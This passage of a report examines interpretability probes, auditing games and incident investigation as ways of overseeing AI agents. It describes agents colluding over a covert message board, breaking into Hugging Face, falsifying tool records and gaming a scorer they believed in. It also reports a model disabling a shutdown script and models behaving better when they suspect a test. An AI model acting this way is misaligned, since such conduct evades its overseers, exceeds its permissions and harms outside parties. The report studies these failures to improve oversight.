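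In another of their experiments, two models denied having a certain goal in identical words. Researchers had trained the goal into one of them, so only its denial was a lie. No one could have told the denials apart by reading the transcripts, but at its usual threshold the probe flagged 94% of the lies and 3% of the honest denials. This is impressive, although if lies were very rare, most of the denials it flagged would still be honest.

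The researchers could check the probe's answers because they had planted the goal themselves. Nobody can check answers this way for goals that a model picked up in ordinary training. The training examples are also mostly artificial, other models wrote nearly all of them, and only 5.5% include any written reasoning. In the long runs of one environment, the probe raised too many false alarms unless the question specifically mentioned a hidden side task, which an overseer might not think to ask about. Cooney and colleagues had earlier found probes ineffective on models with hidden goals, so success seems to depend heavily on the training data and the probe's design.

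How well a probe works may also depend on the kind of lie. In *One Probe Won't Catch Them All*, Natarajan, Jain and colleagues (2026) found that a single improved probe for all deception gained about 3 percentage points over the earlier standard, on the same scale as the 98.7% above. Choosing the best probe for each type of deception, with hindsight, gained about 11. They advise organisations to decide which types of deception they are worried about and build probes for those. *Telling FIBS* suggests that more varied data can help one probe work on a wider range of lies, but an overseer who relies on it is still trusting that new lies will resemble earlier ones.

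### Features and translations

A probe can find only what somebody has labelled, so researchers use sparse autoencoders to look for things they did not expect. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that learns to rebuild each activation as a sum of a few directions, called features, from a large dictionary. Researchers then examine the texts in which a feature is most active and name it. *White-Box Interpretability*, a summary of Anthropic's work on its model Claude Mythos Preview, lists features with names such as "strategic manipulation", "avoiding suspicion" and "guilt and shame over moral wrongdoing".

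This shows an overseer which named features were active while the model worked, and the overseer can test whether they influenced the result. But the overseer has to trust that the names are accurate. If a feature named "strategic manipulation" is also active when the model reads a spy novel, its activity during a business negotiation is weak evidence that the model is trying to manipulate anyone. The dictionary of features also never reconstructs an activation perfectly, and the overseer can't read whatever it leaves out.

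Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) describes a method that produces sentences instead of a list of features. It uses three copies of a model. Researchers record an activation from the first copy. The second learns to describe that activation in words, and the third tries to reconstruct it from the description alone. Training rewards close reconstructions, on the theory that a description must be informative if the activation can be recovered from it. When Claude Opus 4.6 was completing a couplet, the descriptions showed it planning to end on "rabbit" before it wrote the line.

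Anyone can read the descriptions, which is a great advantage, but a close reconstruction doesn't prove that every sentence in a description is true. The descriptions sometimes contain invented details, such as a phrase about a white jacket that appeared nowhere in the text. A reader can catch this kind of error by checking the text, but a false claim about the model's reasoning is much harder to catch because there is nothing to compare it with. Anthropic therefore looks for themes that recur across many descriptions and tries to confirm them by other methods. The method also takes too much compute to run over the whole of a long transcript, because it generates hundreds of words or word fragments for every activation.

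### The search for a planted objective

Researchers can test interpretability tools by training a model to have a hidden objective and having other researchers, who don't know the objective, try to discover it. Marks and colleagues did this in 2025. Google DeepMind's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, published that December, cites the experiment as a direct test of whether people can understand what is going on inside a model.

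Some interpretability tools did let auditors win this game. According to Anthropic, the tools worked by helping auditors trace the model's odd behaviour to the training data that had caused it. Investigators of a real model may not be able to do this, because the relevant data might be extremely rare, or no particular data might be responsible.

Anthropic therefore ran the game again in 2026 without access to that data. The target was a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 in which a single motivation caused dozens of strange habits, including putting chocolate in every recipe and asking for tips. An auditor using natural language autoencoders identified the motivation in 12% to 15% of attempts. Without them, the auditor succeeded in less than 3% of attempts, even with other interpretability tools.

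This is a large relative gain, but the auditor still failed about six times in seven, in a game where there was certainly something to find. A real auditor wouldn't know whether there was. Suppose an overseer thinks there is a 10% chance that a model has a hidden motivation, and the audit would detect it 15% of the time and never raise a false alarm. Detecting the motivation would confirm it, but finding nothing would lower the chance only to 8.6%.

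### What developers found in 2026

Developers now also use these methods on models without planted faults. Anthropic's April 2026 system card for Claude Mythos Preview describes large-scale monitoring of activations during reinforcement learning. When that model cheated on a training task, the translated activations included thoughts about how to avoid detection. The June system card for Claude Mythos 5 says that the model still sometimes takes reckless or destructive actions in pursuit of a user's goals, and that Anthropic's interpretability analyses indicate "it is aware that these actions are transgressive".

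If that is right, it distinguishes a mistake from a knowing breach, which matters for any rule that depends on intention. But the model's "awareness" is inferred from patterns in its activations. A model might represent an action as forbidden without that representation having much effect on its choice.

Most of the findings concern tests. One test examined whether Claude would take destructive actions while coding, such as deleting important files. In 16% of cases, the translated activations showed signs that Claude thought it was being tested, although it never wrote this. The figure was 26% on a standard coding benchmark and below 1% in real conversations with users who had agreed to let Anthropic train on their data. This contrast is reassuring about the method, because a translator that produced these signs regardless of the situation would have produced them in ordinary conversations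 too.

Anthropic used a longer chain of interpretation for Claude Mythos 5.2, released in November. An investigator with interpretability tools reviewed each transcript from an automated audit, and a judge model scored the findings from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more meant that the internal evidence connected the model's awareness of being tested to a concrete choice. cheema (2026) reports in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* that 43% of transcripts reached that level, compared with 32% to 36% for three earlier models. cheema objects that Anthropic offers little or no estimate of how this awareness changed the model's behaviour. The objection is fair, because the 43% figure does not show whether the model would otherwise have behaved worse, or by how much.

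Anthropic had measured such an effect on an earlier model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, by steering, which means adding a direction to a model's activations or subtracting one while it runs. *Unread, Not Unreadable* (Henry, 2026) reports that in 100 scenarios designed to tempt it, the model never took the harmful action, and in over 80% it said it suspected a test. The researchers found directions that seemed to represent this suspicion. Some were the difference between the activations for a scenario described as fictional and one described as real. When the researchers steered the model away from these directions, it mentioned tests less often and took the harmful action in up to 8% or 9% of cases, though most settings gave 0% to 5%. Steering in random directions had neither effect.

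The random directions matter as a control because any interference might have made the model behave badly. The experiment is therefore good evidence that the perfect score depended partly on the model recognising the test, but it is not evidence that the model was plotting. The preceding model had taken the harmful action about 11% of the time without steering, and Anthropic thinks recognising a test mostly reminded Sonnet 4.5 of its principles.

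### How mature the methods are

Steering helped with Sonnet 4.5 even though nobody understood most of what was happening inside it. Drawing on cases like this, Google DeepMind's interpretability team announced in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* that it had stopped pursuing a complete account of how models work, because progress had been disappointing, and would instead work on specific, testable problems. The team wrote that most existing techniques "struggle on today's important behaviours", which involve large models, complex environments, agents and long chains of thought.

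One reason is that most techniques explain a single pass through the layers, while an agent's decision may emerge from thousands of passes with tool results in between. Another is that models can compensate when researchers disable a component, which makes it hard to tell what the component did. Sparse autoencoders had also failed a practical test. The team expected classifiers built on sparse autoencoder features to hold up better on unfamiliar data than ordinary probes, but they mostly didn't. The team still rates sparse autoencoders highly for discovering things that nobody was looking for.

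The simplest method was sometimes enough. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* describes a case in which Gemini 2.5 Pro disabled a script that would have shut it down. White-box methods would have required a lot of resources, so the researchers first read the chain of thought, which suggested that the model was confused about whether finishing its maths problems took priority over shutting down. After they added a line to the prompt saying that shutdown came first, the model always complied.

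Some of this assessment is now out of date. The probes of October 2026 work on long agent runs, at least for the narrow task of detecting whether an agent is doing something it would have to lie about. But investigators of real incidents have hardly used such tools. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, METR and the safety organisation Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI and worked from about 1,300 transcripts. Henry searched METR's 91-page report for the words "activation", "interpretability" and "mechanistic" and found none. METR couldn't even ask the main model involved any new questions.

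In May 2026, the UK AI Security Institute judged white-box methods a "promising backstop" but not yet mature enough to make up for losses elsewhere. Taylor distinguishes linear probes, which some companies already use in their products, from more advanced techniques that remain experimental and unfit for broad safety-critical use. In Taylor's personal view, overseers can usually find a hidden goal developers have planted if the model is aware of it. The UK AI Security Institute also warns that current methods work partly because models happen to represent many things in ways people can interpret, and that further training might change this. If it did, a probe could keep producing scores after the direction it measures had lost its meaning.

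### Who would believe it

Even a reliable method might not persuade the people who have to act. In 2025, Redwood Research's *To be legible, evidence of misalignment probably has to be behavioral* argued that internal evidence of misalignment, meaning aims a model's developers did not intend, is unlikely on its own to trigger a strong response, such as withdrawing the model from use. The essay describes a hypothetical tool trained to report honestly what a model predicts its actions will lead to. The tool reports that an action would have terrible consequences, probably not by accident, but people can't see how the action would cause them, even after an explanation. Redwood Research expects that decision-makers would not respond strongly to such a report, or to a deception probe that fires more often when researchers offer the model a fake chance to escape.

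The claim is narrower than its title suggests. Internal methods could still help researchers find an input that makes the model do something plainly terrible, or help people interpret bad behaviour that has already come to light. Internal reasoning that looked malign and also predicted what the model did might be enough evidence. A company's own engineers could tighten their safeguards because of what a probe found, or use the probe to test remedies.

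The argument assumes that some misaligned models behave in ways people wouldn't recognise as bad, and that nothing else would confirm what the internal methods find about them. Both assumptions are plausible, and the failure rates in the auditing game give outsiders reason to doubt the methods. But Redwood Research says that even a method with extremely strong support from theory and experiment would fail to convince. Its argument therefore depends most on the assumption that boards and officials won't make large sacrifices based on a conclusion they can't check for themselves.

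The essay presents no evidence for this beyond its plausibility, and people do sometimes accept conclusions they cannot verify. Juries can convict on DNA matches because laboratories have tested the technique on samples of known origin and because the defence can hire its own expert. Researchers have tested white-box methods against known answers only for planted lies and planted goals. Until the methods have also been tested on misalignment that arose naturally and was later discovered by other means, a sceptical board would have good reason to hesitate, apart from its lack of expertise. Its reluctance would therefore stem partly from the methods' limited track record, which could improve.

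The main reply is that behaviour becomes weaker evidence as models get better at recognising tests. Apollo Research (2026), which tests models for deception, argues that evaluators therefore need to examine models' internals. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) reports an early experiment that illustrates the problem. Claude Fable 5.2 cheated in 34% of runs in one environment, but in 7% when the prompt began by saying that the environment was part of a benchmark measuring agents' behaviour. The previous version's rate fell only from 57% to 53%.

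This reply is strongest where internal evidence only has to justify a modest step. A board can discount a clean test result because the model may have recognised the test, even if it doesn't believe the model is scheming, and it risks little by asking for a better test. Withdrawing a profitable model because of the same readings would be much harder to justify. The reply is weaker as an answer to Redwood Research's actual claim, because the most persuasive examples end with a change in behaviour that anyone can understand. When researchers suppressed Sonnet 4.5's suspicion that it was being tested, it went from 0 harmful actions in 100 to as many as 8 or 9.

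Google DeepMind's team makes a related argument in a companion essay. The team considers interpretability weak at giving complete or precise explanations, so it doesn't expect the method to prove a model safe, but it sees explaining a single bad act as more realistic. If a model inserts a security hole into monitoring software, investigators need to know whether the model was malicious or confused, and internal evidence could support or weaken either explanation. This example falls within Redwood Research's exceptions because the behaviour is already on record. The team also accepts that anyone who raises the alarm will need rigorous evidence to show to others.

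The evidence that most persuades a layperson is not always the most reliable. Taylor's summary ranks chains of thought among the most compelling evidence for decision-makers, presumably because decision-makers can read them. Activations translated into text have the same appeal. In a test where Claude chose not to blackmail an engineer, one translation read "This feels like a constructed scenario designed to manipulate me". A director would remember that sentence longer than a probe's error rates, even though the probe might have a better record and the translation might be made up.

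A specialist who receives a probe's score can ask what examples the probe was trained on, test it on new ones, and steer the model along the probe's direction to see whether its behaviour changes, so the finding may be legible to them. A board that receives the same score can't do these checks before its next meeting, and a regulator may not have access to the model. Both could instead decide in advance how they would respond. Redwood Research suggests that internal evidence might trigger commitments a company has already made, perhaps in a binding contract. The board would then have to judge the probe's error rates before it knew which release the result might delay.

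## Reconstructing what AI agents did from their records

A board that distrusts a probe can still ask for a record of what the agent did. People can use such records without a theory of how the model works, and outsiders, such as the owner of a website the agent used, hold some of them. But the text of a message, such as the false tip in Philadelphia, may not be enough to identify its sender.

To trace an action, an investigator needs an identity tied to a responsible party, a log of the agent's tool requests and their results, storage the agent cannot alter, and formats that allow records from different systems to be joined.

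### What makes an action traceable

The Singapore document on AI agents includes traceable identity and auditability among its principles. In *Infrastructure for AI Agents*, Chan, Wei and colleagues (2025) distinguish an agent ID, which identifies a particular agent, from identity binding, which connects the agent to a person or company that can answer for it. Similarly, a number plate identifies a car, and a register connects the plate to an owner.

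A digital signature could serve as an agent's licence plate. The company that runs the agent publishes one key and keeps a matching key secret, and its software uses the secret key to sign each request the agent sends. A website can check the signature against the published key to learn which company is responsible. The website doesn't need to know which customer the agent was working for, because the company can keep that in its own records and look it up if something goes wrong. If the agent hands part of the job to a second agent, the second one needs its own ID and a note of which agent started it, so that its actions can be traced back to the first.

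With such a system, the police site's operators could have contacted Anthropic on the day the tip arrived. But they would have had to ask for a signature, and a site that collects tips about murders has good reason to accept anonymous messages. Agent IDs help most on sites that can turn away unsigned requests without much harm.

A useful log entry contains the time, the agent's ID, the exact request, the result and the permissions the agent had at that moment. The software that carries out the requests should write the entry, because an agent that writes its own log can leave things out. The software should then send the entry to a separate machine where the agent's account can't change or delete anything.

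Operators can also make later changes detectable by chaining the entries together with a hash function, which turns any text into a short string that changes completely if a single character does. The hash of each entry depends on its own text and on the hash before it:

h(n) = H(entry n, h(n − 1))

If somebody alters entry 40 in a hash-chained log of 100 entries, every hash from the 40th to the 100th changes. An auditor who received the last hash when it was new can recompute the chain and see that the last hash no longer matches. This shows whether anyone has rewritten the log since then, but not whether the original entries were true. To check that, the auditor needs a record from a different system, such as the log of the website that received the agent's request.

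Comparing logs from two systems can be laborious. One system might use local time and the other Greenwich time, or one might identify an agent by its run number while the other records only an internet address. A shared format makes the names and units consistent. If each request also carries a reference number that both systems record, an investigator can match the lines directly instead of guessing from the times.

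### A complete log with an unclear purpose

Suppose a company asks an agent to send its finance director a table of last month's sales by region. The agent has permission for everything it does, and produces this log:

| Time | Request | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 09:02 | Read last month's orders | 4,112 orders |
| 09:05 | Install a spreadsheet package | Installed |
| 09:07 | Look up the password for the customer database | Found |
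| 09:08 | Export the customer list | 18,000 rows |
| 09:12 | Upload a file to an outside file-sharing site | 2.2 MB accepted |
| 09:13 | Delete the local copy of the customer list | Deleted |

The log is complete and accurate, but an auditor can't tell from it whether the agent delivered the table or stole the customer list. The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, points out that installing a package, looking up a credential and sending an external request each look ordinary alone, and advises companies to monitor whole sequences of actions. But here even the whole sequence fits both explanations. An honest agent might need the customer list because the orders don't include regions, and might delete it afterwards because company policy forbids spare copies.

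Suppose the agent had to file a short plan before it started. It wrote that it would take the regions from the customer list, upload the table of regional totals to the site the finance director uses, and then delete the list. The auditor can check whether the orders really lack regions and whether the director uses that site. The auditor can also compare the size of the upload with the plan. A table of totals for a dozen regions would take up a few kilobytes, but the upload was 2.2 MB, which is about the size of 18,000 customer records at 120 bytes each, so the agent apparently uploaded the list instead.

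That might be theft, or the agent might have attached the wrong file, but the auditor now has a specific discrepancy to investigate. A dishonest agent could have avoided the discrepancy by announcing that it would upload the whole list as a backup, but then a person or a monitor could have refused the upload. The plan has to go into protected storage before the first step, because an agent that explains itself afterwards can fit the explanation to the log.

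### The message board

The break-in at Hugging Face tested all of this on a much larger scale. In July 2026, OpenAI ran its models on ExploitGym, a benchmark in which an agent has to exploit a specified weakness in a piece of software. OpenAI meant to keep the agents apart, but roughly 1,200 of them found a way to leave each other messages on an internal service. They sent more than 70,000 messages and files between July 8 and July 13, and about 700 of the agents joined the attack on Hugging Face, according to *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), by Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR and Ryan Greenblatt, Redwood Research's chief scientist.

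Many of the agents had tasks that may have been impossible. According to OpenAI's technical report on the incident, the benchmark had 898 tasks, including 198 that none of OpenAI's models had ever solved. Those 198 tasks made up 22% of the benchmark but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board.

Hugging Face detected the intrusion and had a good record of it. Its *Security incident disclosure*, published on July 16, 2026, describes how the company used an AI model to work through more than 17,000 recorded events and reconstruct a timeline within hours. The company still didn't know which model had driven the attack. It wrongly suggested a commercial model with its safeguards bypassed or an unrestricted open-weight one, which were natural guesses if a criminal was behind the attack.

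OpenAI had the other half of the evidence. On July 17 it contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether the intrusion had affected OpenAI's data. Two days later an alarm led it to investigate its own agents, and on July 20 it found Hugging Face credentials among files they had stored. Hugging Face had already replaced two of those credentials during its own response and had found the name of an OpenAI server in its investigation. The companies joined their records by hand, a week after the attack ended. Agent IDs alone would not have made this quicker, since agents evading their restrictions can't be expected to sign their requests. OpenAI could have found the connection sooner if it had been reading what its agents wrote.

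### Early signs

Some people at OpenAI had seen parts of this weeks earlier. In late May, an internal team observed an agent using an earlier message board and other agents reaching the internet without permission. On June 27, responders traced a security tool's alarm to agents using the board during a test. The staff on call decided the test could continue, as Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) also reported.

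By July 4, the agents' traffic had knocked out the service that hosted the board. The next day, responders found evidence that someone had taken over the service with administrator rights. OpenAI rebuilt the service, which cleared the board, and resumed its cybersecurity tests on July 7. By July 8, the agents had a new board. OpenAI writes that the board's existence and the significance of the agents' communication "were not apparent" to the leaders responsible for the response.

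Henry argues that the model looked unreadable because nobody had read it. This is true of its internal computations and of most of its reasoning while the tests were running, but people did read some of the records. On June 27 they correctly worked out that the agents had built a message board, but they did not understand what the board made possible. In the four-place terms used earlier, the facts were legible enough to explain a network alarm but not to decide whether to stop the test. The July 5 responders, who were repairing a compromised service, had a different decision to make and were working without the earlier team's observation.

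OpenAI accepts in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) that some early signals "should have triggered an earlier response", but the technical report published the same day uses "could" instead of "should".

### Six days at OpenAI

OpenAI invited the investigators for two days and then asked them back twice, for a total of six days. The conclusions they could draw changed with the records they received.

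| Visit | Records | Result |
|---|---|---|
| July 30–31 | about 80 selected transcripts, then 200 more; the full copy of the board arrived late on the last day | too little time and too much doubt about the data for confident conclusions |
| August 5–6 | the same transcripts and the full copy of the board | the transcripts turned out to cover only about 30% of the agents' activity |
| August 15–16 | 1,196 transcripts, partly overlapping with the earlier ones | a nearly complete set of about 1,300, and the discovery that agents had falsified some records |

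OpenAI had chosen the first transcripts by searching for signs of the steps in the intrusion. This is a sensible way to find the intrusion, but it leaves out surrounding activity that might explain it. On the first two visits, for example, the investigators thought "PHASEONE", a word that appeared often on the board, meant a phase of a joint project. The fuller set of transcripts showed that it was an agent's name. The name usually referred to an agent that had sent hundreds of assignments to others, and so had a large part in organising their work.

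To check how complete the final set of transcripts was, Wijk and colleagues picked 100 messages at random from the main board and had AI agents search the transcripts for the agent that wrote each one. The search found the exact action that sent each of 93 messages, and probably identified the agent behind another six. If the transcripts had covered the agents behind only 95% of messages, a sample would have produced a result this good about 4% of the time. The test is weaker evidence about agents that used other channels, because it sampled only the main board. OpenAI and the investigators both found some communication elsewhere, though they thought it was a small share.

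The investigators also had to fill gaps that better logging would have prevented. The transcripts had approximate start and end times but no times for individual actions, so the investigators estimated those from moments when an agent happened to see a clock. In about 139,000 checks against known times, half the estimates were within 12 seconds, but the worst was about nine hours off, enough to make an effect appear to come before its cause.

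Even the agents could not verify from a message alone which of them had sent it, because they could post on the July board without logging in and under names they had chosen themselves. After one agent accidentally impersonated another, some began to sign their messages. By the end of July 13, nineteen agents had posted public keys and sent 429 signed messages. A signature could show that two messages came from the holder of the same key, but nothing tied the key to a particular run or a responsible person. The investigators could reliably match names to agents only once they had enough transcripts to trace the messages.

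The transcripts were too long for the investigators to read in full. Many ran to millions of tokens, the words and word fragments that a model processes, and a person would need about 100 hours to read a two-million-token transcript. The investigators therefore gave most of the analysis to GPT-5.6 Sol, which produced well over a thousand pages. This used roughly $400,000 worth of computing credits, which OpenAI donated.

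GPT-5.6 Sol was also one of the two models under investigation and accounted for about 5% of the agents in the attack. Wijk and colleagues didn't catch it lying, but they weren't confident that they would have noticed. They found that it tended to adopt the point of view of the agent it was reading about. In one case, an agent used stolen credentials to submit a malicious change under an innocent-sounding description, and the summary didn't make clear that this was deceptive.

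Using another developer's model to read the transcripts would have removed the most obvious conflict of interest, even if that model had other faults. But safeguards can limit which models are usable. Hugging Face first tried commercial models, whose safeguards blocked the analysis because the logs were full of real attack commands, and then used GLM-5.2, an open-weight model that it could run itself. The METR and Redwood investigators also needed OpenAI to switch off some safeguards before GPT-5.6 Sol could do the work. They might still have been able to check a sample of the transcripts with a second model and compare the answers.

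### Falsified transcripts

The agents believed that an automated scorer would read their transcripts and disqualify them if they had cheated, so many looked for ways to change the record. OpenAI's version of the test had no such scorer. In at least 96 of the roughly 1,300 transcripts, or just over 7%, an agent deliberately falsified the results of tool requests.

The falsifications that Wijk and colleagues found were all small trials and easy to spot. Their search missed several cases that they came across in other ways, so the true share is probably somewhat higher. They also looked for subtler examples and found none, which is only mildly reassuring because a good forgery is hard to find. There is better reason to doubt a large hidden effort because they saw nothing between the crude trials and a perfect forgery. They also saw no messages in which agents announced such a forgery, though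 they didn't search the board thoroughly for such messages.

OpenAI's report gives a different impression, stating that none of the attempts it observed to manipulate tool records "affected the logs that our graders or monitors ultimately see". Yet the false results were in the transcripts that OpenAI gave the investigators. Both statements can be true if the graders and monitors use a separate log, or if OpenAI was describing a different set of attempts. The investigators did not see OpenAI's report before publication, and checking it was outside their remit. This leaves outsiders unsure which OpenAI records to trust.

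Chaining the entries would not have exposed these falsifications, because the results were already false when they entered the transcript. The agents' written reasoning often did expose them, because agents discussed the tampering openly. A search for attempts to disguise the reasoning found none. One agent wrote, "Our thoughts aren't necessarily logged?" The investigators suspect that OpenAI's policy of trying not to train on chains of thought may have left agents unconcerned about who read theirs. If so, the policy preserved the reasoning as a source of evidence when the recorded results had become unreliable.

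The message board was less well protected. OpenAI copied it on July 20, after agents had gained administrator rights over the system that stored it. Wijk and colleagues saw agents try and fail to delete or edit messages before July 13, and think it unlikely that anyone materially altered the board. But they couldn't rule it out, because they had no transcripts from the days when the agents' access was greatest. Hourly copies sent to a machine the agents couldn't reach would have shown whether the board had been altered.

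### What the investigators could establish

The records were good enough to answer most questions about what happened. Wijk and colleagues reconstructed the main sequence of events and showed that agents had divided up the work. They attributed about 95% of the agents in the attack to an internal research model and the rest to GPT-5.6 Sol. They also found strong evidence that agents understood the attack was outside their task. Some hesitated over the ethics and a few withdrew, but most carried on. Across all the transcripts, the search found only three to six agents that considered alerting a human, and none that tried.

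The purpose of the attack was harder to establish. OpenAI's technical report describes agents looking for solutions to their tasks. Wijk and colleagues conclude that most were mainly trying to learn how the scoring worked, because they had already found a way to produce the answers and feared that a scorer would reject them. OpenAI's shorter account also mentions this fear. An AI classifier reviewed the reasoning of 100 agents as they joined the attack and found interest in the scorer in 97 and interest in solutions or other agents' runs in 89. It judged the scorer to be the main motive for about 60% and solutions or runs for about 30%. The investigators had no time to check these labels carefully, and warn that the two motives were often hard to separate.

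Both motives would have left much the same log at Hugging Face, since an agent with either motive would search private datasets. Which motive the agent had matters for prevention, because better protection for the answers would do little to deter an agent that already has an answer and is worried about how it will look. It would help more to teach agents to stop and report an impossible task, which OpenAI says it is now doing.

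The investigators don't know why many agents, including the main coordinators of the attack, stopped at the same moment early on July 12. Their agreement with OpenAI excluded questions about whether the behaviour was part of a wider pattern, whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances, and how training had produced the behaviour. OpenAI studied the last question itself and found that complex cheating and serious unauthorised communication had both become more common during a training run that contributed to the main model, and that training had rewarded some of this behaviour. This plausibly explains where the agents' behaviour came from, but no outsider has tested the explanation.

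### OpenAI's claim about monitoring

OpenAI already had monitors reading chains of thought in many of its training runs and most of its internal coding, but not in these tests. OpenAI says its current system would have caught the early activity and paged the security team "more than a day before models breached Hugging Face systems".

This claim is believable because the agents wrote so openly about what they were doing. But OpenAI made it after studying the incident closely and using what it learned to make its retrospective monitoring better at recognising this kind of behaviour. Catching these agents now is therefore weaker evidence that the monitor would catch the next group, which may do something nobody has described to it. The claim also doesn't cover how often the system would have paged staff about harmless runs.

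An alert also doesn't stop anything by itself. The June 27 alarm reached people two weeks before the breach, and they let the test continue. OpenAI's new procedure addresses this more directly than the monitor does. For the most severe alerts, on-call staff are expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. Under this rule, the responders in June would probably have had to stop the test, because the alarm was genuine.

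### The access that investigators need

Before the investigation, METR had listed what independent researchers would need to explain an incident of this kind. The list, as reported in The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*, goes well beyond what METR's staff received.

| Access METR asks for | What the investigators had |
|---|---|
| Ability to run every model involved and try to reproduce the behaviour | GPT-5.6 Sol, but not the model behind about 95% of the attack |
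| Complete transcripts, or the environments in which the agents ran | slightly over 90% of the activity on the board, by the third visit |
| Interviews with staff | conversations in some depth with nine researchers |
| Ability to search training data with AI classifiers | none, since the origins of the behaviour were out of scope |

For the most thorough investigations, METR also wants experiments that remove parts of the training data to see whether the behaviour changes. It acknowledges that a full investigation could take weeks or months.

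The lack of access to the model probably limited the investigation most. OpenAI deactivated and encrypted it after the incident and told the investigators that its own researchers couldn't use it either. This was a reasonable precaution after the model had broken into another company, but it ruled out tests like the one Anthropic ran on Claude Mythos 5, which edited a transcript to see whether the model would still attack. Investigators could have told the research model that no scorer would read its transcript, or given it a task with a known solution, and seen whether it still joined in. They could have run these tests with simulated tools and no connection to any real system. Instead, they had to infer the model's motives from what it had written.

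OpenAI could also remove any non-public information from the published report. It limited direct quotations from the agents' reasoning to thirty, down from over a hundred in the private version, and the investigators paraphrased others. They state that OpenAI removed nothing else important to their conclusions, except where the report notes it. They took no payment, but they acknowledge that a harsh report might discourage companies from inviting investigators in future, and that this affected some of their judgement calls. Readers can give the report considerable weight and still want future investigators to have a right of access that doesn't depend on an invitation.

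### The false tip

The tip to the Philadelphia police required far less investigation. One model had filled in one form, and the request to submit it would have contained the address of a police website. Anthropic was able to describe the episode in October, so records of it had survived. In the 81 days before Anthropic told the police, a person or a monitor could have found the tip by looking at the right record, without decoding a message board or questioning a model.

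A program with the right rule could easily have found it, though a person reading transcripts at random would have struggled to. Because the tasks were made up, Anthropic could have flagged every request that submitted a form to someone else's site. Such a rule works without knowing the model's purpose and can run before the request is sent. It would also have stopped some harmless submissions, such as a search on a shop's website, and somebody would have had to decide whether the rule was worth that disruption.

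## What developers must disclose and what outsiders may inspect

Only people inside Anthropic could check whether the company had such a rule in July. Outsiders depend on what a developer chooses to publish, unless a law or contract lets them see more.

### Specifications, system cards and incident reports

A behaviour specification is a developer's public statement of how its models ought to act. OpenAI has published its Model Spec since 2024, and Anthropic calls its equivalent a constitution. Some faults, such as a false murder tip, are obvious without a specification, but most are less so. Suppose a user asks an agent to find the cheapest train ticket, and the agent signs the user up for a discount scheme without asking. Without a specification, the user can only complain that the agent seemed to overstep. If the specification requires the model to ask before committing a user to anything,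 the user can cite the rule it broke. A researcher can also give the model a thousand similar errands and count how often it fails to ask.

Much of a specification takes judgement to apply, so two careful readers could disagree about whether an agent broke it. Developers also revise their specifications, so anyone judging an old incident needs the version that applied at the time.

A system card reports a developer's safety tests of one model, usually at release. A safety framework is the developer's standing commitment to test for certain dangerous abilities and to have particular safeguards ready if a model has them. By comparing the two documents, a reader can see whether the company reported the tests it had promised and whether the safeguards followed, but not which results it left out or whether the tests were any good. Still, system cards contain some unflattering material. Critics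 could object to Anthropic's 43% figure for Claude Mythos 5.2's awareness of being tested only because Anthropic had published it.

Frameworks are often vague about who carries them out. Researchers at Oxford and SaferAI found no publicly named person or team with the power to pause, restrict or reroute a model, according to Help Net Security. Someone inside each company may well have this power, but after an incident, outsiders don't know whom to ask why nobody used it.

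An incident report describes a past failure so that other companies can look for the same fault in their own systems. The number of reports is a poor guide to safety because it depends on how hard each company looked. If one company has 40 incidents and finds 30 of them, while another has 200 and finds 10, the second will appear three times as safe. To correct for this, a reader needs to know how many transcripts each company searched and how often its search finds failures planted as a test.

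Medicine has a more developed reporting system. The US Food and Drug Administration keeps a database of adverse events involving medical devices. Rost cites it in grading the agency's accountability as strong, but found no systematic way to report errors by sentencing algorithms. Reporting is harder still for AI agents, because people harmed by one may not know that an AI system was involved, whereas a hospital knows which device failed.

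### How much developers publish

*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* scores companies out of 100 for what they disclose about their flagship models. The average fell from 58 in 2024 to 40 in 2025. Some of the fall may come from changes to the index, which added criteria and scored companies such as Alibaba, DeepSeek and xAI for the first time. Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the decline* reports that Meta's score dropped from 60 to 31. Adding companies can't explain that drop, though the new criteria might explain part of it.

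Stanford University (2025) sorts the 13 companies into clusters that scored around 75, 35 and 15, with IBM at the top. Companies disclosed least about their training data, the computing power they used for training, and what happens after release. According to Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index*, the four developers that sell to businesses earned about five times as many points as the other nine for disclosures about how they build their models. This may be because business customers can refuse to sign a contract until they get answers.

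*The 2025 AI Agent Index*, by Staufer, Feng and colleagues (2026), examined 30 agents. The developers of 25 disclosed no results from their own safety tests, and 23 agents came with no information about outside testing. Of the 13 most autonomous agents, only four had any published safety evaluation of the agent itself. This is a serious omission, because a model that behaves well in a chat window may behave differently once it has access to a browser and a user's saved passwords.

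### The law in December 2026

Most of the disclosure these indexes measured was voluntary. More of it is now compulsory, although several rules in the table do not yet bind anyone.

| Rule | Who discloses | What | To whom | When | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Articles 12–14 | providers of high-risk systems | instructions, known limits and oversight measures, plus built-in logging | organisations that use the system | before use | originally due August 2026; the European Commission proposed a delay |
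| EU AI Act, Article 86 | organisations that use high-risk systems | the system's part in a decision | the person affected | on request | originally due August 2026; depends on the same high-risk categories |
| EU AI Act, Article 53 | developers of general-purpose models | a summary of training content; technical documentation | the public; the EU's AI Office | at release; on request | applies since August 2025 |
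| EU AI Act, Article 55 | developers of the most powerful general-purpose models | serious incidents | the AI Office | without undue delay | applies since August 2025 |
| California's SB 53 | large frontier developers | a safety framework and a report on each new model; risks from internal use; critical safety incidents | the public; the state's Office of Emergency Services for the last two | at release; every three months by default; within 15 days | in force since January 2026 |
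| New York's RAISE Act | large frontier developers | a safety framework; safety incidents | the public; a state office | incidents within 72 hours | signed; due to start on January 1, 2027 |
| China's TC260 framework | AI developers | explanations of how systems produce their outputs | no fixed recipient | no fixed date | guidance |
| SAFE AI Act, US Congress | AI companies | access for government evaluators inside the company | the federal government | not yet settled | discussion draft |

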